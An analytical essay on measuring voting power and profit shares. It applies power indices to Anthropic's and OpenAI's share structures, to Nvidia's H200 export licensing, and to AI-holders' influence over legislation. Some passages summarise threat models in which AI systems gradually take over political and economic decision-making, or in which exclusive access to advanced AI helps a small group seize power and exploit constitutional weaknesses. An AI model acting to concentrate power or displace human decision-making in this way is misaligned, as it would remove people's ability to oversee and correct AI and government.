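The voting premium is how much more a share costs than an otherwise identical share with fewer votes or none. If the voting share costs 105 and the non-voting share costs 100, the premium is 5%. Rydqvist (1987), in *The Pricing of Shares with Different Voting Power*, studied companies on the Stockholm Stock Exchange whose shares differed only in their votes. The premium was very small at some companies and far above 100% at others.

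Rydqvist gives two reasons why anyone would pay for voting power. One is that control brings private benefits at the other shareholders' expense, in which case the buyer is paying for P-power. The other is that shareholders honestly disagree about how to run the company, and a buyer wants to make sure it adopts the better plan. That buyer is paying for I-power, because every shareholder gains or loses from the plan however they voted. Rydqvist built his theory on the second reason, although he measured voting power with the Shapley value, which most people associate with prizes.

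Applying the Shapley value to a company with thousands of small shareholders requires a method that John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley devised in 1961, the theory of oceanic games. It treats the few large shareholders as individuals and the small ones as an "ocean" of infinitely many tiny voters. Suppose one large holder has a fraction w of the votes, less than half, and joins the ocean's queue at a random point. The large holder is the pivot if the small holders ahead in the queue have less than half of all the votes but would have at least half with the large holder's votes added. The chance of this is

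w / (1 − w)

With 40% of the votes, the large holder is the pivot two thirds of the time, and the small holders together have the remaining third of the power.

| Large shareholders | Ocean's share of votes | Ocean's share of power | Power divided by votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with 20% | 80% | 75% | 0.94 |
| One with 40% | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |
| One with 51% | 49% | 0% | 0 |
| Two with 40% each | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

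In the last row, two large holders balance each other, so the small holders often settle the result, and a vote in the ocean carries two and a half times its proportional share of power. If the Shapley value describes companies well, the premium in everyday trading among small shareholders should be high in companies like this and close to zero where one owner has a majority.

Rydqvist tested the prediction on 20 companies from 1975 to 1983 and 40 companies in 1984 and 1985. He adjusted the prices for how many extra votes each high-vote share carried and for the proportion of such shares in the company. The Shapley value predicted the premium, but the relationship was not statistically significant until 1983. The average premium rose from close to zero in the 1970s to roughly 5% in the last three years, when competition for control of Swedish companies had increased sharply. Rydqvist also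 found support for two predictions about the prices of large blocks of shares and about which companies were likely to see power struggles.

The failure before 1983 counts less against the index than it seems to, because the premium was near zero and left little for any theory to explain. The results also show the limits of an a priori measure. An analyst can calculate the Shapley value for any list of shareholders, but it predicted prices only after competition for control increased. Shareholdings also became much more concentrated over the same period, so competition may not be the whole explanation.

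In a 1994 study, Luigi Zingales found a much larger premium on the Milan Stock Exchange, where voting shares cost about 82% more than non-voting ones on average. He inferred that private benefits of control were very large in Italy. On this view, a small shareholder's vote is valuable when the controlling side has something worth taking and rivals for control may need that vote. The 82% premium could therefore reflect a large prize, a high chance that the vote is decisive, or some of each, and the price alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

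### A premium without a prize

In *The Voting Premium*, Levit, Malenko and Maug (2024) dispute the idea that the premium measures voting power at all. Their model, which has no takeovers and no controlling shareholder, has one large minority shareholder, the blockholder, and many small ones. They trade shares, and whoever owns shares afterwards votes on a proposal. They all see the same public evidence about the proposal's quality, but some need stronger evidence than others to support it.

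In this model, the median voter is the shareholder who agrees with the result whatever the evidence turns out to be. The blockholder can move the median voter closer to its own view by buying shares, because it gains votes and tends to buy from the shareholders who disagree with it most. Those shareholders expect the company to do badly, so they will sell for less.

The voting premium is what the blockholder gains from one more vote, minus the extra it must then pay for shares. This definition leads to three cases.

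- **Positive.** Buying pushes up the share price so much that the blockholder stops early. It could still use another vote, so votes command a premium.
- **Zero.** Shares are cheap enough for the blockholder to keep buying until it is the median voter. Another vote would not change any decision, so it pays nothing extra for one, although its voting power is now large.
- **Negative.** The blockholder's votes help the small shareholders more than they help the blockholder. Suppose that everyone dislikes a proposed merger, but the small shareholders dislike it more. If the blockholder's purchases make the merger less likely and so raise the value of a share by £1 in its own eyes and by £3 in theirs, the small shareholders will ask for more than the votes are worth to the blockholder. It buys fewer shares than it would if they had no votes.

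CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Voting Premium of Stock* notes that several studies, including a later one by Rydqvist, have found negative voting premiums in some companies. These are hard to explain with theories based on takeover battles.

The zero case explains why Levit and colleagues consider the premium generally unrelated to standard measures of voting power. The premium is the value of the next vote, while a measure such as ψ covers all the votes a shareholder already has. The £750,000 that the construction company put on A's vote in the earlier example was the value of everything A's three votes could do. Levit and colleagues suggest that the premium a bidder offers for high-vote shares in a takeover is closer to this total value. Rydqvist cites four such bids in the United States, with premiums from 83% to 200%.

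In the model, the premium can be positive even without a prize to divide or private benefits, because the blockholder cares what the company does. A positive premium is therefore not enough to show that the winners are taking a prize. The premium can also be zero when there is a prize, since a shareholder whose control is already secure may be collecting private benefits and have no use for another vote. To establish P-power, an analyst needs direct evidence of the benefits, such as contracts with the controlling owner's other firms at unusual prices.

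This argument is theoretical, and Levit and colleagues support it mainly by showing that it fits findings that had seemed to conflict. One is that the premium is highest around shareholders' meetings, which suggests that ordinary votes matter as well as takeovers. Another is that the price gap between voting and non-voting shares appears to be largest in economies where contests for majority control are rare. This seems to conflict with Rydqvist's account of Sweden, where the premium rose as contests became more common. Both can be true, because one compares countries and the other follows a single market over time, but together they make it unwise to treat the premium as a simple measure of any one thing.

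The two approaches agree about rival blockholders. In the extension of the model with several blockholders, conflict between them can raise the premium, and in the oceanic game two opposed holders with 40% each make small holders' votes valuable. But the Shapley value is the same whether the two large holders are rivals or allies, even though allies who always vote together have 80% of the votes and leave the small holders with no influence.

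### Who votes and who profits at three AI companies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has put the separation of votes from profits into its charter in unusual detail. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock:

- Class A, the class on sale to the public, has one vote per share and a claim on profits.
- Class N has the same claim on profits but no vote except where the law requires one. Its holders are mainly business partners.
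- Class F is a single share belonging to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It has 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. It elects a majority of the board and has no claim on profits.
- Class E goes to employees other than the founders. It votes only on certain limited matters and has no claim on profits.

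The public share sale closed on 20 November 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects four, though one of those four seats requires an additional approval. The trustees, rather than the shareholders, choose the trustees' successors by majority vote.

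OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, separates control from profit differently. When it reorganised in October 2025, it gave a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The Foundation received about 26% of the equity and Microsoft about 27%. Any shares issued since then will have diluted both stakes.

| Holder | Votes or appointment rights | Economic share | Date |
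|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote through Class F, plus their Class A votes | 12.6% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | None | November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Amazon | No general vote | 14.6% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Google | No general vote | 13.4% | November 2026 |
| Anthropic: buyers in the public sale | Part of the 49.9% that all Class A holders share | About 8% | November 2026 |
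| Anthropic: its Public Benefit Fund | No general vote | About 5% | October 2026 |
| OpenAI: OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes the directors | About 26% | October 2025 |
| OpenAI: Microsoft | Does not appoint directors | About 27% | October 2025 |
| OpenAI: employees and other investors | Do not appoint directors | About 47% | October 2025 |

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the two companies' stakes, and *Anthropic IPO* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gives the founders' combined stake. The figure for buyers in the public sale is the number of shares sold divided by the total number of shares, about 13.4 billion, inferred from Amazon's and Google's holdings.

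SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, uses the older method of giving some shares more votes than others. It raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, compares SpaceX's high-vote shares to those that let Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders fund decade-long bets, but warns that similar shares have often protected failing managers.

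The share of equity needed for a voting majority depends on the ratio of votes between share classes. If a company's high-vote shares carry ten votes each and its other shares carry one, someone who holds only high-vote shares needs just over 1/11 of the equity, or about 9.1%. A holder who stays above that level can sell most of a stake without losing any I-power. Anthropic has no such minimum, because Class F has 50.1% of the vote however few other shares the founders keep. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they gave away that proportion of what they hold now, their economic share would fall from 12.6% to about 2.5%, and they would still control the general vote.

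### Calculating I-power at Anthropic

In a general shareholders' vote that needs a simple majority, the founders' company can pass or block any proposal alone, so its Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 1 and every Class A shareholder is a dummy. Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

The founders' company is itself a committee. If each of the seven founders has one vote in it and a majority decides, each founder's measure is 5/16, as in Machover's committee of seven.

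The public's votes can matter if a founder leaves. Lichtenberg explains that when no majority of founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A votes. Six founders can tie three against three, in 20 of their 64 possible divisions. The Class A majority then decides, so if we treat it as one voter, its I-power rises from 0 to 5/16. If another founder leaves, the remaining five cannot tie unless somebody abstains, so the Class A majority's I-power falls back to 0 if everyone votes. Class F lapses once the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days.

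Board decisions need a separate calculation. Suppose a decision needs four of the seven directors, and each director votes the way whoever elected them wants. The trust's four directors then decide everything, and the founders' three never affect the result. The founders are all-powerful in shareholder votes but dummies on the board, so quoting only their 50.1% leaves out the more important voting game.

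However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, any two of the three can overrule the third.

| Decision | Founders | Trust | Employees | Amazon and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General shareholders' vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Board decision that nobody can overrule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision on which founders and employees can overrule the trust | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

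The last row is calculated as if the employees were a single voter and overruling the trust had no downside, so it probably understates the trust's influence. The middle row may overstate it, because directors are supposed to use their own judgement. The law also requires the board of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of other people affected by the company, and the company's stated public purpose. If all seven directors vote independently, each has a measure of 5/16, and the trust's influence consists of choosing four of them.

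None of these measures shows who receives the profits. The founders' Shapley–Shubik index on general votes is also 1, and using it to predict their share of dividends would overstate that share by 87 percentage points. The index would apply only to private benefits the founders could take by winning those votes, and a board majority elected by someone else limits what they could take.

Anthropic's share sale also offers a rough measure of the voting premium, which was zero. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares at $83 each, the same price the public paid for Class A shares with votes. The oceanic game predicts a premium of zero when one holder has a majority. But the match is weak evidence for the theory, because Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, and that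 alone would keep the two prices close. The buyers were also suppliers or business partners, with other reasons to invest.

### Suppliers with no vote

Amazon and Google have an I-power of zero in every row of the table, yet Anthropic depends on both. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. In 2023, customers who bought Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds brought in 11% of the company's revenue. From January to September 2026, their share was roughly 44%. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that these providers may put their own computing needs first and can see its prices on their platforms.

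Financing gives suppliers another way to influence Anthropic. Google's agreement with Anthropic still offers another $10 billion, subject to conditions. The chip maker AMD will invest up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic's use of its chips reaches agreed milestones. Broadcom supplies equipment, owns shares in Anthropic and offers to lend it money for the rent. Zinner points out that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

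A measurement can include a supplier, just as it can include the only firm able to build the bridge. Suppose a large training run needs Google's chips, and the board is equally likely to approve or reject the run. Google's I-power over whether the run takes place is then 1/2. If Amazon could supply the chips instead, and was as likely to agree as to refuse, Google's I-power would be 1/4. A refusal by Google would be less plausible if its contract imposed heavy penalties for breaking it.

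Anthropic's promise to pay regardless of use helps the suppliers, because Anthropic can't threaten to take that money elsewhere. But the size of the payments doesn't make them P-power. Most of the $121.3 billion pays for computing that costs Google money to provide. Only what Google gained above the going rate by threatening to withhold that computing could count as a share of a prize.

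## Which notion fits AI-holders in public decisions

A company's charter and accounts show who votes and who has a claim on the profits. A public decision, such as a law on AI or a rule on chip exports, has no such record of who gains, and AI-holders have no vote on it. One could argue for either notion as a measure of their power.

### The case for each notion

P-power suits someone who mainly worries about who gets the wealth that AI creates. If many decisions each send most of the gains to a few companies, it may not seem to matter whether those companies caused each decision. Payments are also easier to trace than influence. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which compares the power of the public, states, companies and AI systems, argues that economic power can concentrate even while productivity rises, if AI systems serve companies' aims and workers cannot share in the benefits.

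People who prefer I-power answer that a gain is not power if somebody else can revoke it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future that supports this view, although it concerns ordinary citizens, not AI-holders. Citizens stay wealthy through share ownership, government redistribution or a basic income, while AI systems take over the work and most economic decisions, leaving them little say in what happens next. An AI-holder that lives on government contracts could be in a similar position, well paid for as long as the government chooses to pay.

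The argument about revocable gains is weaker than it seems, because votes are revocable too. In the committee of three, A would lose its veto if somebody lowered the quota from 5 to 4, but that doesn't mean A had no power before the change. A better question is whether the AI-holder could affect the decision to take its gains away. That decision has its own voters and voting rule, so it needs a separate measurement of I-power.

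A third answer is to report I-power and gains separately, because either can be large while the other is zero. This is the best of the three, as long as a gain counts as P-power only when the AI-holder took part in dividing the prize.

### How control can grow without office

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians may still make decisions in name while relying on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Nobody would need to plan this, since governments would adopt the systems because they are faster and cheaper than officials and because other governments were adopting them too.

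Their second route is through taxes. They compare a future state where AI systems do most of the work to today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Rentier states have less reason to listen to their citizens and can use their wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. The future government would draw much of its revenue from AI profits, so it would have a reason to look after whoever produced them. On this argument, an AI-holder gains influence by paying taxes that the government comes to depend on. A large government contract has the opposite effect because it makes the AI-holder depend on the government, and an analyst who looked only at the size of the payments could easily confuse the two.

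*The Digital Gorilla* adds a third route. If AI systems select what citizens see before public institutions notice a new topic, the state's authority depends on information it does not control. The paper also lists ways each side can restrain the other: companies can lobby, donate to politicians and own infrastructure the state needs, such as cloud computing, while states can pass laws, restrict exports and nationalise. So a government's dependence on an AI-holder does not settle which would win a dispute.

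AI could also help someone bypass the voting rule. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who warn that exclusive access to advanced AI could help a small group plan a seizure of power and find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. A count of swings measures influence only while the rule stays in force, so it would not reflect this risk.

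These are mostly arguments about what could happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that concentrated access to AI could give a few organisations disproportionate political authority, but argues that concentration alone does not show that people would be permanently disempowered. Anyone who claims that it does must also explain why the available means of correction would fail.

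Kulveit and colleagues propose some political measurements, including the complexity of legislation, the role of AI systems in forming policy, and how well democratic procedures still influence results. The first two could mislead, because a legislator may use an AI system to draft a long and complicated bill that does exactly what the legislator intended. Measuring the system's influence requires asking whether different advice from it would have produced a different law.

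### Three legislators and an AI-holder

An AI-holder has no vote. Suppose three legislators have one vote each and decide by majority. Each legislator has an I-power of 1/2 and scores 1/3 on both the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices.

Suppose the legislators are voting on a law that would spend 100 on computing and pay the AI-holder 40 of it, whatever the AI-holder does. If the law passes, the AI-holder's share of the gains is 40/100, or 40%. The law's chance of passing is 1/2 whether or not the AI-holder wants it, so the AI-holder's influence is 1/2 − 1/2, or 0, and in Barry's terms it is lucky if the law passes. The payment is not P-power either, because the AI-holder took no part in dividing the 100.

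Now suppose that the law pays the AI-holder nothing, but two of the three legislators always follow its system's advice. The law gets two votes and passes if the system recommends a yes, and fails if it recommends a no. If the AI-holder controls the advice, its influence is 1 − 0, or 1, and it decides every vote. The formal indices are still 1/3 for each legislator because the voting rule has not changed, even though the third legislator can no longer affect any result.

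Real followers are less obedient. Suppose each legislator who uses the system follows its advice 60% of the time and otherwise votes by coin toss, independently of the others. Each then votes yes with probability 0.8 if the advice is yes and 0.2 if it is no.

| Legislators who use the system | Chance of passing if the advice is yes | Chance of passing if the advice is no | Influence of the advice |
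|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Two | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.792 |

A system that many legislators consult can therefore have a large effect even if each of them often ignores it.

The last column measures the influence of the advice, which may be greater than the influence of the company that owns the system. Suppose two legislators always follow the system, but the AI-holder can choose its recommendation on only one bill in ten, and the other recommendations are unrelated to what the AI-holder wants. The AI-holder's average influence is then 0.1. Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that much power will pass to AI systems themselves rather than to a small group of people. In that case the legislators would have lost influence without any AI-holder gaining as much.

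An AI-holder may instead be needed to carry out laws. Suppose the legislators again vote independently, but no law can take effect without the AI-holder's systems. A law now needs the AI-holder and any two legislators. If these four players join in random order, the AI-holder is the pivot whenever it comes third or fourth, because at least two legislators have already joined. That happens in half of all orders, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 1/2. The legislators have 1/6 each.

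The AI-holder has a swing when at least two of the three legislators vote yes, which happens in four of their eight possible divisions. Each legislator has a swing when the AI-holder agrees and exactly one of the other two legislators votes yes, which happens in two divisions. There are 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 swings in total, so the AI-holder's Banzhaf index is 4/10, or 2/5. Its I-power is 4/8, or 1/2.

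If there is a fund of 100 to divide, the nucleolus gives all of it to the AI-holder, for the same reason that it gave A the whole prize in the committee of three. The AI-holder and any two legislators could take the whole fund without the third, so they have a complaint unless the third gets nothing. The same holds whichever legislator is left out, so all three get nothing. As before, this assumes that the legislators undercut one another.

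Being necessary also gives an AI-holder less control than giving advice that others always follow. An AI-holder that is merely necessary can stop any law, but it cannot pass one that two legislators oppose. Coleman's power to prevent action is 1 in both cases, but the necessary AI-holder's power to initiate action is only 1/3, because changing its vote would pass the law in 4 of the 12 divisions in which a law fails.

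Finally, suppose two rival AI-holders could each do the job. A law needs two legislators and at least one of the rivals. An AI-holder is now the pivot only if at least two legislators have joined before it and its rival has not. With five players, the calculation is as follows:

- Exactly two legislators come first: 3 possible pairs × (2! × 2!)/5! = 12/120
- All three legislators come first: (3! × 1!)/5! = 6/120

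The sum is 18/120, or 3/20. Each legislator's index rises from 1/6 to 7/30. The nucleolus now gives each legislator a third of the fund and the rivals nothing, because the rivals can undercut each other. An AI-holder has a swing in 4 of the 16 ways the other four players can choose, so its I-power is 1/4.

| The AI-holder's position | I-power | Money from a fund of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The law pays it whatever it does | 0 | 40 if the law passes |
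| It controls advice that two legislators always follow | 1 | 0 |
| No law can take effect without it | 1/2 | 50 (Shapley–Shubik) or 100 (nucleolus) |
| It or a rival must carry out the law | 1/4 | 15 (Shapley–Shubik) or 0 (nucleolus) |

Adding a rival halves the AI-holder's influence, assuming the two choose independently, but it reduces the AI-holder's share of the prize, as measured by the nucleolus, to zero. Competition between AI-holders may therefore limit what they can charge more than what they can block, especially if rivals tend to refuse the same things.

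### A US rule on AI chips

The decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China illustrates these distinctions. Nvidia is an AI-holder only in the loose sense that it makes the chips many advanced AI systems run on. It had no vote on the decision but stood to gain a great deal from it. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, President Donald Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would allow sales of the H200 and the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, in exchange for a 25% fee.

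The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The bureau, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, had until then presumed it would refuse licences for these chips. It would now consider each application separately. Exporters have to certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year.

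The bureau issued the rule without a vote, under powers Congress granted in 2018 that allowed it to skip the usual public comment period. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) describes Trump as the final decision-maker on export controls. A formal calculation would therefore treat the president as the only voter, with an I-power of 1, and give 0 to Nvidia, AMD and every member of Congress.

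| Party | Formal role in the rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | None | A chance to sell the H200 in China and keep 75% of the revenue |
| AMD | None | The same chance for the MI325X |
| US government | The president decided and the bureau wrote the rule | 25% of the revenue |
| Chinese buyers | None | Possible access to better chips |
| American testing laboratories | None | Paid work checking shipments |

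Several kinds of evidence suggest that Nvidia had informal influence. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million through an industry association. Its sources said that Teter spoke several times a day to officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The report is good evidence that Nvidia tried to influence policy, but weak evidence that it succeeded.

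The order of events is a little more informative. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Trump approved the sales after intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. But Trump might have approved them anyway, for the revenue or as part of a wider China policy. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a different reason in a bureau statement, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

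Caputo and Curi provide the most direct evidence. They report that Huang largely succeeded in convincing Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips would keep it dependent on American technology and discourage it from developing its own. If so, Nvidia changed the beliefs of the people who made the decision. The evidence would be stronger if it also showed what Trump and Lutnick believed before Huang spoke to them.

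Licensing decisions under the rule need separate evidence. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. Two of them said Kessler sometimes told staff to overrule objections from other departments, according to Stanciuc. This shows that the objecting departments had little influence over those licences, but not why Kessler acted. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that senior Democrats on two congressional committees have opened an investigation, which could help. Letters or messages from before the decision would be more useful than recollections.

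Influence should be measured separately for each AI-holder, because a decision that pleases one may be a defeat for another. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* contrasts Huang's position with that of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who thinks the United States should not sell powerful chips to China. Whatever influence Nvidia had should therefore not be credited to the whole AI industry.

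### Who could stop the sales

The rule allowed Nvidia only to apply for licences. For H200 chips to reach Chinese buyers, the American government, Nvidia and the Chinese government all had to agree. If each decided by tossing a coin, each would have an I-power of 1/4 over whether the chips arrived. In fact, the American government and Nvidia were both willing, so the decision was left to the Chinese government.

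Beijing had no part in making the American rule, but it prevented most of the gains from it by withholding its approval. Stanciuc reports that H200 chips piled up in Hong Kong, and that in November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped selling licensed chips of that family to China.

American officials may also have had this kind of control over each other. Caputo and Curi report that three times in 2026 Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick's department did not carry it out. A department spokesperson denied part of their account. If the rest is right, Lutnick's position resembled that of the AI-holder without which no law can take effect. But the president can replace a commerce secretary, and The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)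 reports that senior officials were discussing whether to remove Lutnick.

### Whether the sales were a prize

P-power requires a fixed prize, and the revenue from chip sales was not fixed. For each product, the rule capped shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers, so the cap rose and fell with American demand. Below the cap, revenue depended on how many licences the bureau granted and how many chips Beijing let in.

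People who had not supported the decision could also gain from it. AMD could apply for licences on the same terms whether or not it had lobbied for them. The 25% fee goes to a government that also serves the people who opposed the sales. If the chips help the Chinese army, as critics fear, the harm will fall on supporters and opponents alike. I-power is therefore the right measure for most of what was at stake.

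The fee itself comes closer to P-power, because Nvidia agreed to it in return for permission to sell. But 25% of the revenue is not 25% of the prize, because Nvidia has costs. Suppose a chip sells for 100 and costs Nvidia 40 to make and deliver. The two sides then divide 60, with 25 (42%) going to the government and 35 (58%) to Nvidia. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, each would get 30, because both have to agree. The cost of 40 is invented, so this example shows how to make the comparison but doesn't test the index. A real test would require Nvidia's actual costs and the profit it gave up by not selling the same chips elsewhere. It would also require assuming that the government cared only about the money, which is hard to believe of a decision about national security.

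### When gains pay for later influence

Supporters of P-power have a good reply to the claim that gains without influence are not power: the money may buy influence later. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, cites Zingales's 2017 argument that a firm with market power has the means and the motive to acquire political power, which it can use to protect its market. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that companies or countries with a temporary lead in AI could use it to shape regulation in ways that make the lead permanent.

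This is a reason to measure at two dates, first what the AI-holder gained from one decision and then how much that gain changed a later one. Treating the later influence as part of the original gain would count the same money twice, when the AI-holder receives it and again when the AI-holder spends it.

Under the law that pays the AI-holder 40 whatever it does, the AI-holder gains 40 in the first year and has no influence. The next year, the legislators vote on whether to pay it another 40. It spends 4 on a campaign that raises one legislator's probability of voting yes from 1/2 to 3/4. That legislator's I-power is 1/2, so the increase of 1/4 raises the chance of renewal by 1/8, from 1/2 to 5/8. This adds 5 to the AI-holder's expected payment, which is 1 more than the campaign cost.

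The second measurement must also account for what would have happened without the first payment. If the AI-holder was already rich and would have run the same campaign anyway, the 40 added nothing to its influence. Its opponents may also respond. If they lower a second legislator's probability of voting yes from 1/2 to 1/4, the chance of renewal falls back to 1/2. The AI-holder has then spent money on politics without improving its chances, although they might have been worse if it had not campaigned.

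In Nvidia's case, the first measurement is the money from H200 sales, which seems to have been small. The second concerns the annual defence bill, where members of Congress wanted to add new limits on chip exports. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften these limits. Few H200s had reached China, so profits from those sales are unlikely to have paid for the lobbying. Nvidia could already fund it, though the hope of future sales may have been a motive.

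The lobbying did not keep the limits out of the bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export bills. One would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the combined bill, and the H200 remained subject to case-by-case review. Nvidia may have influenced the H200's exclusion from the ban, or Congress may never have planned to cover the older chip. Comparing drafts from before and after the lobbying would help show which.

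Influence can also decline quickly. The Korea Times describes growing support in Congress for export limits after a scandal forced Huang out of Nvidia. A measure of Nvidia's influence taken in December 2025 would have been a poor guide to its influence a year later.

### A reporting template

A report on an AI-holder should cover one party and one decision, and give the date. The right-hand column fills in the template for Nvidia and the H200 rule as of early December 2026.

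| Entry | What to report | Nvidia and the H200 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formal influence | Who voted, under what rule, and the AI-holder's I-power from its own votes | 0. The president decided, and nobody held a vote |
| Informal influence | Advice, payments and necessary cooperation, with the evidence for each and an estimate of how the result would have differed | Probably above 0 but unmeasured. Officials reportedly accepted Huang's arguments, and no H200 sale could happen without Nvidia |
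| Share of gains | The amount, the total, the period, and whether the AI-holder bargained for its share | 75% of revenue before costs, after agreeing to a 25% fee. Sales were slow, and Nvidia had stopped them by November |
| Who could take the gains away | Each person or body that could do so, what they would have to do, and the AI-holder's influence over that step | The president by reversing the policy, the bureau by refusing licences, Congress by passing a law, and Beijing by blocking imports, as it had largely done |

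An analyst with no evidence about informal influence should write "unknown" rather than zero, because zero means that the decision would have been the same whatever the AI-holder wanted. The last entry needs the same care. If Congress could revoke a gain but half its members relied on the AI-holder's advice, the gain would be much safer than it appears from the law alone.

If the AI-holder later spends its gains on politics, the decision that spending is meant to affect needs a separate report, which lists the spending under informal influence. Rivals also need separate reports. Anthropic's report would also show a formal influence of 0 over the H200 rule, but its chief executive opposed such chip sales, and the government allowed them.
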